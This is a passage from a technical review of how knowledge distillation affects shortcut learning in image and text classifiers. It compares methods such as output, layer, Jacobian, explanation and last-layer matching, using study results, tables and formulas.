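None of these experiments included a planted shortcut, so any conclusion about shortcuts is an inference. If the shortcut lies along a strong direction and the hard feature along a weak one, distillation should increase the student's reliance on the shortcut. A large, bright digit in the corner of a photograph might be a shortcut of this kind. A faint shortcut may lie along a weak direction, in which case distillation should help filter it out.

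Nagarajan and colleagues show that this filtering can be useful. They gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of the images in CIFAR-100 and distilled a network into another of the same design. The teacher scored 69.8 per cent on the test set and the student 72.7 per cent. Wrong labels mostly affect the weak directions, so they influenced the student less than the teacher. The student could also learn less from conflicting counterexamples, because a flamingo with the spoonbill's digit looks much like a mislabelled picture to a network that has already learned the shortcut. If the teacher fits such examples only weakly, its student may fit them even less.

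In the formula, the second factor approaches 1 in every direction if the teacher trains for long enough, and the student then learns just as it would from labels. Stopping the teacher early is therefore risky when the hard feature is slow to learn. In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Nagarajan and colleagues found that distilling from a teacher that classified every training example correctly improved the student, while distilling from one that had fitted only half of the dataset harmed it. Switching to ordinary labels partway through training hurt students of the first teacher but helped students of the second. A developer with reliable labels can make the same switch when the teacher is weak on its own training data, although training on labels would also favor the shortcut if the shortcut is fully reliable.

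### When a teacher's robustness passes on

Many training methods aim to make a network less dependent on shortcuts. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) asked whether students keep that benefit when they learn from a teacher trained in this way. They tested eight such methods, along with standard training, on networks of five sizes, using two image datasets and two text datasets. In one image dataset, the task was to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, and the shortcut was gender. In the other, Waterbirds, the shortcut was the background. The text tasks were to decide whether one sentence implied another and whether two questions meant the same thing. In both, a model could often guess the answer from the number of words the pair shared.

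Cheng and colleagues took each model's score on ordinary test examples and subtracted its score on examples where the shortcut is misleading. A larger gap indicates more dependence on the shortcut. They then compared each distilled student with its teacher and with a matching model trained using the same debiasing method but no teacher. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

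| Comparison | Ordinary examples | Misleading examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Undistilled twin and distilled student | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

These figures are best taken as approximate. If all three averages in a row covered the same runs, the difference in the gap could not exceed the sum of the other two differences, which is 12.4 points in the first row and 2.1 in the second. The contrast between the rows is still large. Students fell far short of their teachers, but students of the same size trained without a teacher had most of the same shortfall.

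The gap can also grow without the student getting worse at the hard task, if the student improves on ordinary examples and stays the same on misleading ones. On the text datasets, distillation left scores on misleading examples within about one point of the twins' scores, and across the experiments it tended to raise scores on ordinary examples.

The results on the image datasets are more concerning. Cheng and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. On this measure, the smallest students scored 7.5 points lower with the second-largest teacher than with no teacher. With the largest teacher, they scored only 1.9 points lower, so the harm did not grow steadily with the teacher's size.

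Robustness generally transferred best between models of similar size. When the smallest student learned from a teacher without debiasing, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up increased the student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student may be unable to imitate a much larger teacher, and that the debiasing and distillation losses may interfere with each other.

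They then tried three remedies to reduce the average difference between the teacher's gap and the student's, which was 12.7 points. Training both models on better-balanced data reduced it to 8.2. Distilling through a chain of models, each one size smaller than the last, reduced it to 9.9, and starting the student from some of the teacher's weights reduced it only to 11.5. Better data helped more than either method of bringing the student closer to its teacher, but it also changed the teacher's training as well as the student's.

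### Why the answers differ

The studies differ on whether distillation increases shortcut use, partly because they measured different things. A flip test changes only the cue, whereas the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured compares two sets of examples that may also differ in difficulty. That gap also grows when a student gets better at the easier set. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far training had progressed along each direction in the data, but a direction may not correspond to a shortcut.

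Only in the parity experiment had the teacher mastered the hard task on data without a useful shortcut. In the traffic experiment, the teacher learned from data with the same shortcut as the student's data and relied on it. The teachers in the debiasing experiments were trained to resist shortcuts but probably still used them to some extent. In the theorem, teacher and student are the same linear model trained on the same inputs.

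The distillation temperature also affects how much of the teacher reaches the student. Abbasi distilled the same student from each of two equally accurate teachers and measured which teacher's pattern of uncertainty it matched more closely. At a temperature of 1, students matched their own teacher no more closely than the other, because the teacher's targets were almost the same as plain labels. At a temperature of 4, they matched their own teacher more closely, even when the two teachers differed only in their random starting weights. A student that copied only its teacher's top answers did not match that teacher more closely either. A developer who picks a robust teacher and then distils at a temperature of 1 may therefore get nearly the same student as one trained on labels.

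The higher temperature also passed on weaknesses. The teachers were worse than a label-trained student at detecting unfamiliar services from familiar categories, by at least one standard score. Students distilled at a temperature of 4 became worse at this too.

The studies also used different losses. Abbasi gave 10 per cent of the weight to the labels, while Nagarajan and colleagues used only the teacher's outputs in most of their experiments. Cheng and colleagues combined distillation with various debiasing losses, but do not report the temperature or how they weighted the distillation and debiasing losses. If the labels agree with the shortcut in every example, even a small weight on the labels rewards a student for using the shortcut.

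These results suggest that distillation usually makes a small network rely on shortcuts only slightly more than it would anyway, but that an ordinary robust teacher does not eliminate this reliance. A teacher can help only to the extent that its outputs on the distillation data differ from the shortcut's predictions. Two recent methods try to create this difference.

### A specialist teacher trained on clean data

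Developers often have a large dataset they do not trust and time to check only a small part of it by hand. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a specialist teacher on the checked part, a balanced fifth of the images in which the shortcut is absent. The student trains on the other four fifths, where the shortcut is present, and learns from both the labels and the teacher. It has to match the teacher's predictions at several intermediate layers as well as at the output.

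The main tests involved detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and recognising malignant lesions in skin photographs. A fifth of the training data is only about 580 X-rays or 220 skin images. Boland and colleagues planted one of several shortcuts in the student's images, such as faint noise over the whole picture or a small square in a fixed place. They then measured the share of diseased cases that the student detected, and the difference in this share between cases where the shortcut pointed to the disease and cases where it pointed away from it. A difference of 1 means that the student always detects the disease when the shortcut points to it and never when it points away.

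| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, labels only | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.409 | 0.056 |
| Shortcut at 100%, labels only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| Shortcut at 100%, specialist teacher | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Shortcut at 75%, labels only | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| Shortcut at 75%, specialist teacher | 0.364 | 0.127 | 0.066 | 0.145 |

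The percentages measure how strongly the shortcut was linked to the class in the student's data. At 100 per cent, the data contained no counterexamples, as in the condition where the parity students failed completely. At that level, a student trained on labels alone followed the shortcut almost entirely, while one with a specialist teacher nearly matched the results of clean training in three of the four cases.

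A clean teacher can help even without counterexamples, and the earlier analysis of the loss suggests why. The shortcut predicts every label, but it does not fully predict the outputs of a teacher that has never learned to use it. That teacher is more confident about some diseased lungs than others, and it is sometimes wrong because it trained on only a few hundred images. To match these outputs, the student has to respond to something other than the shortcut. The teacher's uncertainty also discourages the student from becoming very confident based on the shortcut, which is the explanation that Boland and colleagues emphasise. The bird teachers also ignored the pasted digits, but matching their outputs did not protect the students. These teachers were right more than 97 per cent of the time, so their errors gave the students little reason to look beyond the digit. Matching inside the network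 may also matter, as discussed in the next section.

The results of the X-ray and skin experiments look better than a developer should expect, because training stopped when the loss no longer improved on validation images that had the shortcut equally often in both classes. A developer who does not know the shortcut would not have such a validation set. To address this, Boland and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic brain scans, with validation data that had the same bias as the training data, and they report an improvement there as well.

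The measure also reflects effects other than the shortcut. On the skin images with noise, the network trained on clean data had a difference of 0.409, although it had no reason to use noise as a cue. Noise obscures texture that a network needs to recognise disease, so a network can detect fewer cases in noisy images without using the shortcut. The student with a specialist teacher had trained on noisy images, which may partly explain why it did better than the network trained on clean data.

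Training the final model directly on the clean images, without a teacher, may work if there are enough of them, but a large network can easily memorise a few hundred images. Boland and colleagues found that AlexNet, a compact network, could serve as the specialist teacher for a more modern student with a different design. Only the compact network then has to learn from the small clean dataset, while the larger student still benefits from the full dataset. They also found that a specialist trained on the task worked better than a teacher trained only on the general images in ImageNet.

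Someone who checks hundreds of images by hand will probably miss a few that contain the shortcut. The formulas from the section on counterexamples give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that the shortcut is set to agree with the class in 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the teacher's examples and is random in the rest. The teacher's gradient for the hard task is then about 99.8, 99 or 98 per cent of its normal size, so the teacher should learn that task almost as quickly. Even a teacher that had learned nothing of the hard task would do best with a logit of only 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 for the shortcut, whereas a teacher that gives 0.99 to the right answer has a logit gap of 4.6. These values assume two classes and plenty of data. With a few hundred images, the teacher could rely on the shortcut more than this if the disease is hard to learn.

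### An early checkpoint as a warning

Clean data may not exist. Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, instead get information about shortcuts from the teacher's training history. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the teacher) from early in training may show what the finished teacher learned to ignore.

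The method works as follows:

1. The developer keeps the teacher's checkpoint from 15 per cent of the way through training, along with the finished teacher.
2. Both versions process the same images. For each image, the method subtracts the finished teacher's internal features from the early teacher's.
3. It finds the four directions in which these differences are largest and treats them as suspected shortcuts.
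4. The student learns from the labels and the finished teacher's outputs as usual. One additional loss pushes its features towards those of the finished teacher and away from those of the early one. Another penalises the student if its features point too strongly along the four suspected directions.

Raza and colleagues tested the method on 13 teacher-student pairs. According to their tables, it produced the most accurate student in 11 and beat ordinary distillation in 12. The improvements were modest. The largest they report over ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100 was 1.33 percentage points, for a student with a very different design from its teacher. On one pair with similar designs, accuracy rose from 80.22 to 80.50 per cent. When either of the two additional losses was removed, that student did no better than with ordinary distillation.

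They also tested six of the students on images with blur, noise and other kinds of damage, using a relative error score rather than the percentage of wrong answers. Compared with ordinary distillation, the method lowered the error for five students, usually by less than one point, and raised it for the sixth from 93.7 to 94.2. An existing method that uses earlier checkpoints as examples to follow increased the error for five of the six, in one case from 86.2 to 90.9. This supports the idea that early checkpoints behave in ways that a student should not copy.

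It is less clear that those habits are shortcuts. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that damaged images alone do not test for shortcut use, and they also evaluated some students on images with altered styles. They report that their students' features pointed away from the suspected directions, while those of ordinary students did not. But the training loss rewarded the students for this, so the result shows that training worked as intended, not that the method had identified a shortcut.

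The theory behind the method requires the teacher's shortcut features to change more between the two checkpoints than its useful features do. This may not be true, because an early teacher has not yet learned many useful features, so part of the difference between the checkpoints is skills the finished teacher has gained. If those skills dominate, the penalty could discourage the student from learning them. In support of their assumption, Raza and colleagues found that the suspected directions were closer to the main directions of the early teacher's features than to those of the finished teacher.

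Even if the assumption holds, the method can detect only shortcuts that the teacher used early in training and later stopped using. The bird teachers were trained on ordinary photographs, which did not encourage them to use digits, so an early checkpoint would probably not reveal that digits were a problem. The method would also miss the problem if a teacher relied on the digits throughout training, because they would influence both checkpoints. It is better suited to a teacher whose own training data contained a shortcut along with enough counterexamples to correct it. The method also requires access to the teacher's internal features and an early checkpoint. When the researchers replaced the early checkpoint with a copy of the finished teacher briefly retrained at a high learning rate, accuracy on the pair mentioned above was 80.18 per cent, no better than with ordinary distillation.

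### Too small, or led astray

Anti-Shortcut Distillation did worse than ordinary distillation for only one student, and the drop was small, from 73.32 to 73.13 per cent. That student had about a sixth of its teacher's parameters, making it the most heavily compressed of the students with the same type of design as their teachers. Raza and colleagues suggest that such a small network may need simple cues because it cannot represent the more complex features that would replace them. In the test with damaged images, it was also the only student that benefited from copying early checkpoints, which fits their explanation.

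A student that fails to learn a hard feature may be too small to represent it, or may have learned a shortcut even though it was large enough to learn the feature. A better teacher or better data will not help a student that is too small. If the problem is the shortcut, a larger student may still follow it when it predicts every answer.

Training a student on data without the shortcut can distinguish the two causes. The bird students recognised the species well when no photographs had digits, so their poor results when every photograph had one were due to displacement. The parity students learned the hard task at every shortcut rate below 100 per cent, so their failure at 100 per cent was also due to displacement. The causes are harder to separate in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because the undistilled twins learned from the same biased data. The results show that distillation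 was not the main reason students did worse than their teachers, but they do not show how well students of that size would have done on clean data.

The two causes can also combine. A small network may be able to learn the hard feature, but less accurately than its teacher. In the traffic study without a planted cue, a student trained on labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.913 in one week of evaluation data, compared with 0.964 for a teacher of five larger networks. A student gains more from a cue that is usually right when it classifies the traffic less reliably without that cue.

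The formula by Ye and colleagues for dividing weight between a noisy hard feature and a noisy shortcut can illustrate the size of this effect with some invented numbers. Suppose the shortcut has a noise variance of 0.10. If the teacher can compute the hard feature with a noise variance of 0.04, the best predictor gives the shortcut 29 per cent of the weight. If the student can compute the hard feature only with a variance of 0.10, the shortcut gets 50 per cent. The student then relies on the shortcut almost twice as much as its teacher, even though each uses the best predictor available to it. The pattern in Abbasi's flip tests could arise in this way, without any fault in distillation or lack of training time.

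In that situation, more training would not make the small student as robust as its teacher, but counterexamples could still help. If counterexamples raised the shortcut's noise variance to 0.40, the same student would give the shortcut only 20 per cent of the weight, less than the teacher gave it before they were added.

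## Choosing what the student must match

Once the developer has a dataset and a teacher, they still have to choose which properties of the teacher the student must match. Output matching uses only the teacher's answers, which a fully reliable shortcut can predict almost completely. But the teacher also computes thousands of intermediate values for every image, and these may vary with the bird even when the answer doesn't.

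### What the outputs leave out

Suppose a teacher classifies birds as one of two species, and its logit gap is 8 for one flamingo photograph and 12 for another. It gives "flamingo" probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999, so a student can match them almost exactly while treating the two photographs the same. The teacher's activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) may still differ a lot, for example because one of the birds is bending its neck.

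A student that reads only the digit produces the same activations for both photographs. Let $a_T(x)$ be the teacher's activations at some layer, and $\bar a_s$ their average over all images with the digit $s$. If the student has to match these activations under a squared-error loss, the lowest loss it can reach from the shortcut alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|a_T(x)-\bar a_{s(x)}\|^2\big].$$

This is the variance of the activations among images with the same digit. It is zero only if the teacher's activations are identical for all flamingos, and likewise within each of the other species.

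The remaining error can do the work of counterexamples. Suppose one activation measures the curve of the bill and equals $m+d$, where $m$ is the average for the species and $d$ is the individual bird's deviation from it. The student adds $w$ times the curve it sees to $v$ times the species average, which it can get from the digit. Its error is

$$(1-w-v)\,m+(1-w)\,d.$$

With a fully reliable digit, the first term is zero whenever $w+v=1$, but the second is zero only when $w=1$, so both are zero only at $w=1$ and $v=0$. Just after the student has learned the shortcut, the gradient for $w$, as a share of its initial value, equals the share of the variance that lies within species. If that share is 30 per cent, the hard feature retains 30 per cent of its initial gradient, the same as in output matching with conflicting counterexamples and a shortcut rate of about 0.84.

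The calculation is optimistic because it treats the curve of the bill as a single feature that the student can learn directly. Much of the variation within a species comes from pose, distance and background, and a student can learn to reproduce these without learning to tell a limpkin from a bustard. A student that matches the activations imperfectly can also use the digit to fill in what it misses.

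### Jacobian matching

Instead of its activations, the student can match the teacher's sensitivity to changes in the input. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, so for an image it describes how each class score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. At every training step, Jacobian matching computes this table for both networks and adds the squared difference to the output loss:

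$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\|^2\big].$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that this is equivalent to distillation with noisy inputs. For a squared-error loss and small random noise $\xi$ of variance $\sigma^2$ in each input value,

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\|f_S(x+\xi)-f_T(x+\xi)\|^2\approx\|f_S(x)-f_T(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\|^2.$$

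By matching the teacher's Jacobian, the student learns what the teacher would output for slightly altered copies of each image, without anyone generating the copies. The Jacobian's size depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, so the two networks can have different designs. For five classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 752,640 entries.

In principle, Jacobian matching should help even at a shortcut rate of 1. Suppose the teacher's logit gap is $4.6h$ and the student's is $Hh+Ss$, where $h$ is the hard feature and $s$ is the shortcut. If $h$ and $s$ agree in every example, output matching requires only $H+S=4.6$. If both features are inputs that can vary continuously, the Jacobian penalty is $(H-4.6)^2+S^2$, which is zero only when the student ignores the shortcut.

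Wu and colleagues tested Jacobian matching on their parity data with the multilayer perceptron. The students reached each accuracy threshold in fewer steps than with output matching when some of the distillation examples lacked the shortcut, but they still never learned the hard task when every example contained it.

One possible reason is that the penalty in that experiment compares the derivatives of probabilities, not logits. When the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.99, that probability changes about a hundredth as fast as the logit gap, so the squared penalty is about 10,000 times smaller. Parity is also a problem because flipping one hard bit can move the answer towards either "odd" or "even", depending on the other bits. These derivatives therefore average out to almost zero over the dataset and give an untrained student little direction.

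Jacobian matching had a subtle effect on the collages of photographs, clothing and boxes. Students learned less from cues that appeared only in the distillation dataset, and on some test sets they did better with features that only the teacher had seen in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method is useful when the teacher's data are cleaner than the student's, as they are in the bird experiment. However, the method brought the student's outputs on the test sets closer to the teacher's only when both had trained on the same dataset, and otherwise moved them further away.

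Derivatives also describe only the effects of small changes. Slightly altering the pixels of a 0 does not turn it into a 1, so a student could match the teacher's derivatives on every training photograph and still change its answer when someone replaces the digit.

### Contrastive distillation

Contrastive distillation compares the features in the last hidden layer of each network, just before the classes are scored. It projects both sets of features to vectors of length 1, $r_T$ for the teacher and $r_S$ for the student. A small additional function, the critic, then estimates the probability $h$ that the two vectors came from the same image. Student and critic train together to maximise

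$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}[\log h(r_T,r_S)]+N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different images}}[\log(1-h(r_T,r_S))],$$

with $N$ mismatched pairs for every matching one. The critic's estimate rises with the similarity of the two vectors:

$$h=\frac{e^{r_T\cdot r_S/\tau}}{e^{r_T\cdot r_S/\tau}+N/|D_{\text{distill}}|},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply it responds and $|D_{\text{distill}}|$ is the number of distillation examples.

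This training increases the mutual information between the two networks' features, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. If a student uses only the digit, its features can share at most $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats with the teacher's when the five species are equally common. The critic can use these features to distinguish a flamingo from a crane, but not one flamingo from another. To share more information with the teacher, the student has to learn something about the individual photograph.

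Wu and colleagues found that this loss strongly suppressed the transfer of the box on the collages, especially when only one of the two datasets contained it. When both did, students could still learn the box. Of the three losses they compared, contrastive distillation brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's, but it was the slowest to train and reduced accuracy by around 40 per cent. They expect longer training to shrink this drop but did not test that. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the robustness is real, because a student that learns less overall will also learn less of the shortcut.

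### Matching layers

Layer matching adds a separate loss at each of several layers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\sum_l\alpha_l\,\mathcal{E}_l.$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ set the importance of each layer. Since the student's layers are usually narrower than the teacher's, the standard version trains an adapter, a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$, to convert the student's activations $a_S$ into the teacher's format:

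$$\mathcal{E}_l=\mathbb{E}\big[\|W a_S+b-a_T\|^2\big].$$

This adapter can hide a shortcut. Suppose one of the student's activations is plus or minus 10 depending on the digit, and another is plus or minus 0.1 depending on the bird. If the teacher's activation is plus or minus 1 depending on the bird, the adapter can multiply the student's first activation by 0 and its second by 10. The layer loss is then zero, but the digit signal reaching the student's next layer is still 100 times stronger than the bird signal.

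Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, designed SubDistill to avoid this problem. It is meant for cases where the student needs only part of what the teacher knows, such as five kinds of wading bird out of 1,000 classes. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs the teacher on the distillation images and records its activations at several layers.
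2. For each image, the method takes the log-ratio of the probabilities of the teacher's first and second choices. It then calculates $c_T$, the sensitivity of this margin to each activation.
3. At each layer, it selects as many directions as the student's layer has activations, favouring those that contribute most to the margin. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$.
4. The student trains to match its outputs to the teacher's and its activations to the teacher's activations along the selected directions.

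With the teacher's activations centred on zero, the third step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle a_T,c_T\rangle_U\big]+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle a_T,a_T\rangle_U\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle c_T,c_T\rangle_U\big],$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_U$ is the dot product within the selected directions. The first term favours directions that contribute to the teacher's decision. The other two keep the calculation stable by favouring directions in which the activations or the sensitivities are large. The problem has an exact solution, the leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, so this step needs no training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns into principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions with the most variance regardless of their effect on the answer.

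The loss in the fourth step is

$$\mathcal{E}_l=\mathbb{E}\big[\|V(a_S-\mu_S)-U^\top(a_T-\mu_T)\|^2\big],$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average activations. The adapter $V$ has to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the student's activations but not stretch them. If the loss reaches zero, any two photographs are exactly as far apart in the student's layer as they are in the teacher's selected directions. The student can no longer keep a large digit signal next to a tiny bird signal. The method also divides each layer's loss by the size of the teacher's signal there, so the developer has only one weight to choose instead of one per layer.

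SubDistill helps even when the data contain no planted shortcut. On the wading birds, it raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV4 student from 89.1 per cent with output matching to 96.8, and from 77.1 to 91.2 when only a quarter of the training images were available. Chormai and colleagues then removed one component at a time. When they did not subtract the student's average activation, accuracy fell from 96.8 to 93.3 per cent on the birds, and from 60.9 to 47.7 on a harder task with pictures of people. Choosing the directions by PCA, rather than by their effect on the teacher's answer, made little difference on the birds (96.5 per cent) and improved the result on domestic cats. On clean data, the benefit therefore came more from making the loss easier to minimise than from how the directions were chosen.

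### The bird benchmark

The 2026 benchmark with digits pasted onto bird photographs compared SubDistill with output matching and three older methods that also match layers. Attention transfer compares maps of where in the image each network's activations are strongest. VID, short for variational information distillation, maximises the mutual information between layers. VKD uses orthogonal adapters, as SubDistill does, but does not select the directions that matter for the task. Chormai and colleagues report the following accuracies on photographs with random digits, in per cent:

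| Teacher and student | Training photographs with a digit | Output matching | Attention transfer | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| | 50% | 83.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| | 100% | 45.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 0% | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| | 50% | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
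| | 100% | 32.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | 50% | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 92.1 |
| | 100% | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

When every training photograph contained a digit, SubDistill scored 34 to 41 points higher than output matching. Both methods used the same images and teachers, so the difference came from what the student had to match. Even with output matching, the small ResNet18 scored well above chance.

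However, SubDistill did not solve the problem. The MobileNetV4 student still lost 30 points compared with training on clean photographs, and the EfficientFormerV2 student lost 38. The small ResNet18 lost only 7, perhaps because it has the same overall design as its teacher, which makes their layers easier to pair up.

SubDistill's advantage may come from its choice of directions to match. Matching layers alone doesn't explain it, because for MobileNetV4 all three older methods did slightly worse than output matching when every photograph had a digit. An orthogonal adapter doesn't explain it either, since VKD has one. A teacher's early layers respond to the edges of a digit as they do to any other edge, so a student that has to match everything in those layers learns to represent the digit too. SubDistill tends to leave out directions that hardly affect the teacher's answer, which probably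 include many of those that encode the digit. Nobody has repeated the component tests on photographs with digits, so this explanation is still a guess.

Chormai and colleagues chose their settings in a way that favoured the methods that match layers. They tried five values for the weight of the layer losses, from 0.01 to 100, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on held-out photographs with random digits. Output matching has no such weight, so they used these photographs only to decide when to stop its training. A developer whose held-out photographs all have matching digits could not choose the weight this way.

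Boland and colleagues also report large gains for students that matched a specialist teacher's predictions at several layers, when every student image contained a shortcut. Neither their study nor the bird benchmark separates the effect of a well-chosen weight from the effect of the loss itself.

### Matching explanations

A heatmap of the pixels behind an answer would show the bird for the teacher and the corner of the photograph for a student that reads digits. Explanation matching turns this difference into a training loss. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add it to output matching:

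$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T(x),E_S(x))\big),$$

where $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the two networks' heatmaps for the class that the teacher predicts. For ordinary networks they use GradCAM, which takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each map by its effect on the class score, and adds them up.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the type of bird in every training image. The teacher was a network that its developers had guided to base its predictions on the bird. Four kinds of student trained by output matching scored between 20.5 and 27.5 per cent on test images that paired each type of bird with the other background. Adding explanations to what the students had to match raised their accuracy to between 32.2 and 37.8 per cent. Guessing between the two classes would give 50 per cent, so even the improved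 students followed the background more often than the bird.

Some of the students' errors may come from the teacher. One student trained by output matching was right on 20.5 per cent of the swapped images and agreed with the teacher on 55.5 per cent. The student and teacher can both have been right on at most 20.5 per cent, so they must both have been wrong on at least 35 per cent. In a separate comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that blending images and training five times longer further improved agreement with the teacher.

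Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, go further and train almost the whole student on explanations alone. They use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one class score and passes it back through the network until every pixel has a share. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ is its weight to unit $i$ in the next layer, and $z_i$ is the total input to unit $i$, then unit $j$ receives

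$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{w_{ji}a_j}{z_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)}\,R_i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. GradCAM stops at a late layer and assumes that each position there corresponds to the same position in the image. LRP follows the calculation all the way to the pixels.

For each image, the method picks the teacher's top class half of the time and a random other class the rest of the time, so the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer. It then computes the heatmaps $g_T$ and $g_S$ and minimises

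$$\frac{\|g_T-g_S\|_1}{\sqrt{\|g_T\|_1\,\|g_S\|_1}},$$

averaged over the full heatmaps and several coarser versions, which are easier to match. The student normally receives a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer. When the teacher is too different for this, Bassi and colleagues train the student's last layer by output matching and all earlier layers by explanation matching, so the two losses never compete for the same weights.

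Every training and validation image in three datasets contained a planted shortcut cue. In the first dataset, each digit had its own colour. In the second, each of two dog breeds wore a different tie, and in the third, each type of object had its own kind of background. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, first on images with a new or missing cue, then on images with the cues swapped between classes.

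| Training | Digits | Dogs | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 16.9 / 0.2 | 78.2 / 62.4 | 20.6 / 9.8 |
| Output matching | 92.6 / 87.3 | 80.2 / 75.2 | 60.7 / 52.4 |
| Feature matching | 92.1 / 85.1 | 51.5 / 53.5 | 68.1 / 65.2 |
| Input-gradient matching | 95.6 / 87.7 | 64.4 / 72.3 | 17.7 / 16.4 |
| LRP matching | 98.2 / 98.3 | 81.2 / 77.2 | 71.0 / 69.2 |
| Teacher | 98.7 / 98.7 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 71.4 / 71.4 |

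LRP matching nearly equalled the teacher on digits and objects. On dogs, it beat output matching with swapped ties by only two of the 101 test images, so that result is weaker than it looks. Input-gradient matching, which is similar to Jacobian matching but compares the derivatives of one class score at a time, did well on digits but failed to converge on objects.

Output matching did surprisingly well on coloured digits, even though the student started from random weights and the colour always identified the digit. The shape of a digit is much easier to learn than the species of a bird, and the teacher's soft targets for a badly written 3 may depend on how much it looks like an 8. But the result was sensitive to the learning rate. When Bassi and colleagues reduced it from 0.01 to 0.001, the gap between results on ordinary and swapped colours grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points. With LRP matching,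 the gap stayed at about one point.

In the test with objects, the student had the same design as the teacher and started with a copy of its weights, so the result does not show that a small network trained from scratch could learn as much. The teacher was given each object with its background replaced by random noise, while the student was given the original image. LRP matching thus taught the student to ignore a background that the teacher never received. The teacher's accuracy fell to about 15 per cent on the original images.

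### Reusing the teacher's last layer

Even a student with good internal features can go wrong at the last layer, where it turns them into an answer. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, avoid training this layer. Their method, DeTT, has three steps:

1. A separate network with the student's design trains on the labels. The examples it gets wrong are probably counterexamples, so they receive 50 times the usual weight.
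2. The student receives the teacher's last layer, which stays frozen. If the student's features have a different size, a small trainable projector converts them.
3. The rest of the student, including the projector $\Pi$, trains to match the features $\phi_T$ that the teacher's last layer receives.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(x)\,\|\Pi(\phi_S(x))-\phi_T(x)\|^2\big],$$

where $k(x)$ is the weight of the example. If the student matched the features exactly, its answers would be the same as the teacher's.

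Lee and Lee tested the method on two image datasets (Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs) and two text datasets. One text task was to recognise toxic comments, with mentions of a demographic group as the shortcut. The other was to judge how two sentences are logically related, with words such as "never" as the shortcut. The teachers had used full information about the shortcuts in training. Each score is a model's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination of class and shortcut it handled worst.

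| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Outputs and labels, equal weight | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Output matching | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Features and teacher's last layer | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |

Dropping the labels from ordinary distillation raised the score by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 points on the blond hair task. The change requires nothing extra, and the result fits the earlier argument that training on labels rewards a student for following the shortcut.

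On the image datasets, most of DeTT's remaining advantage over output matching comes from the extra weight on counterexamples. Output matching with the same weighting scored 86.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 89.1 on blond hair, within about a point of DeTT. On sentence pairs, however, matching the features and copying the last layer added 13 points before any reweighting.

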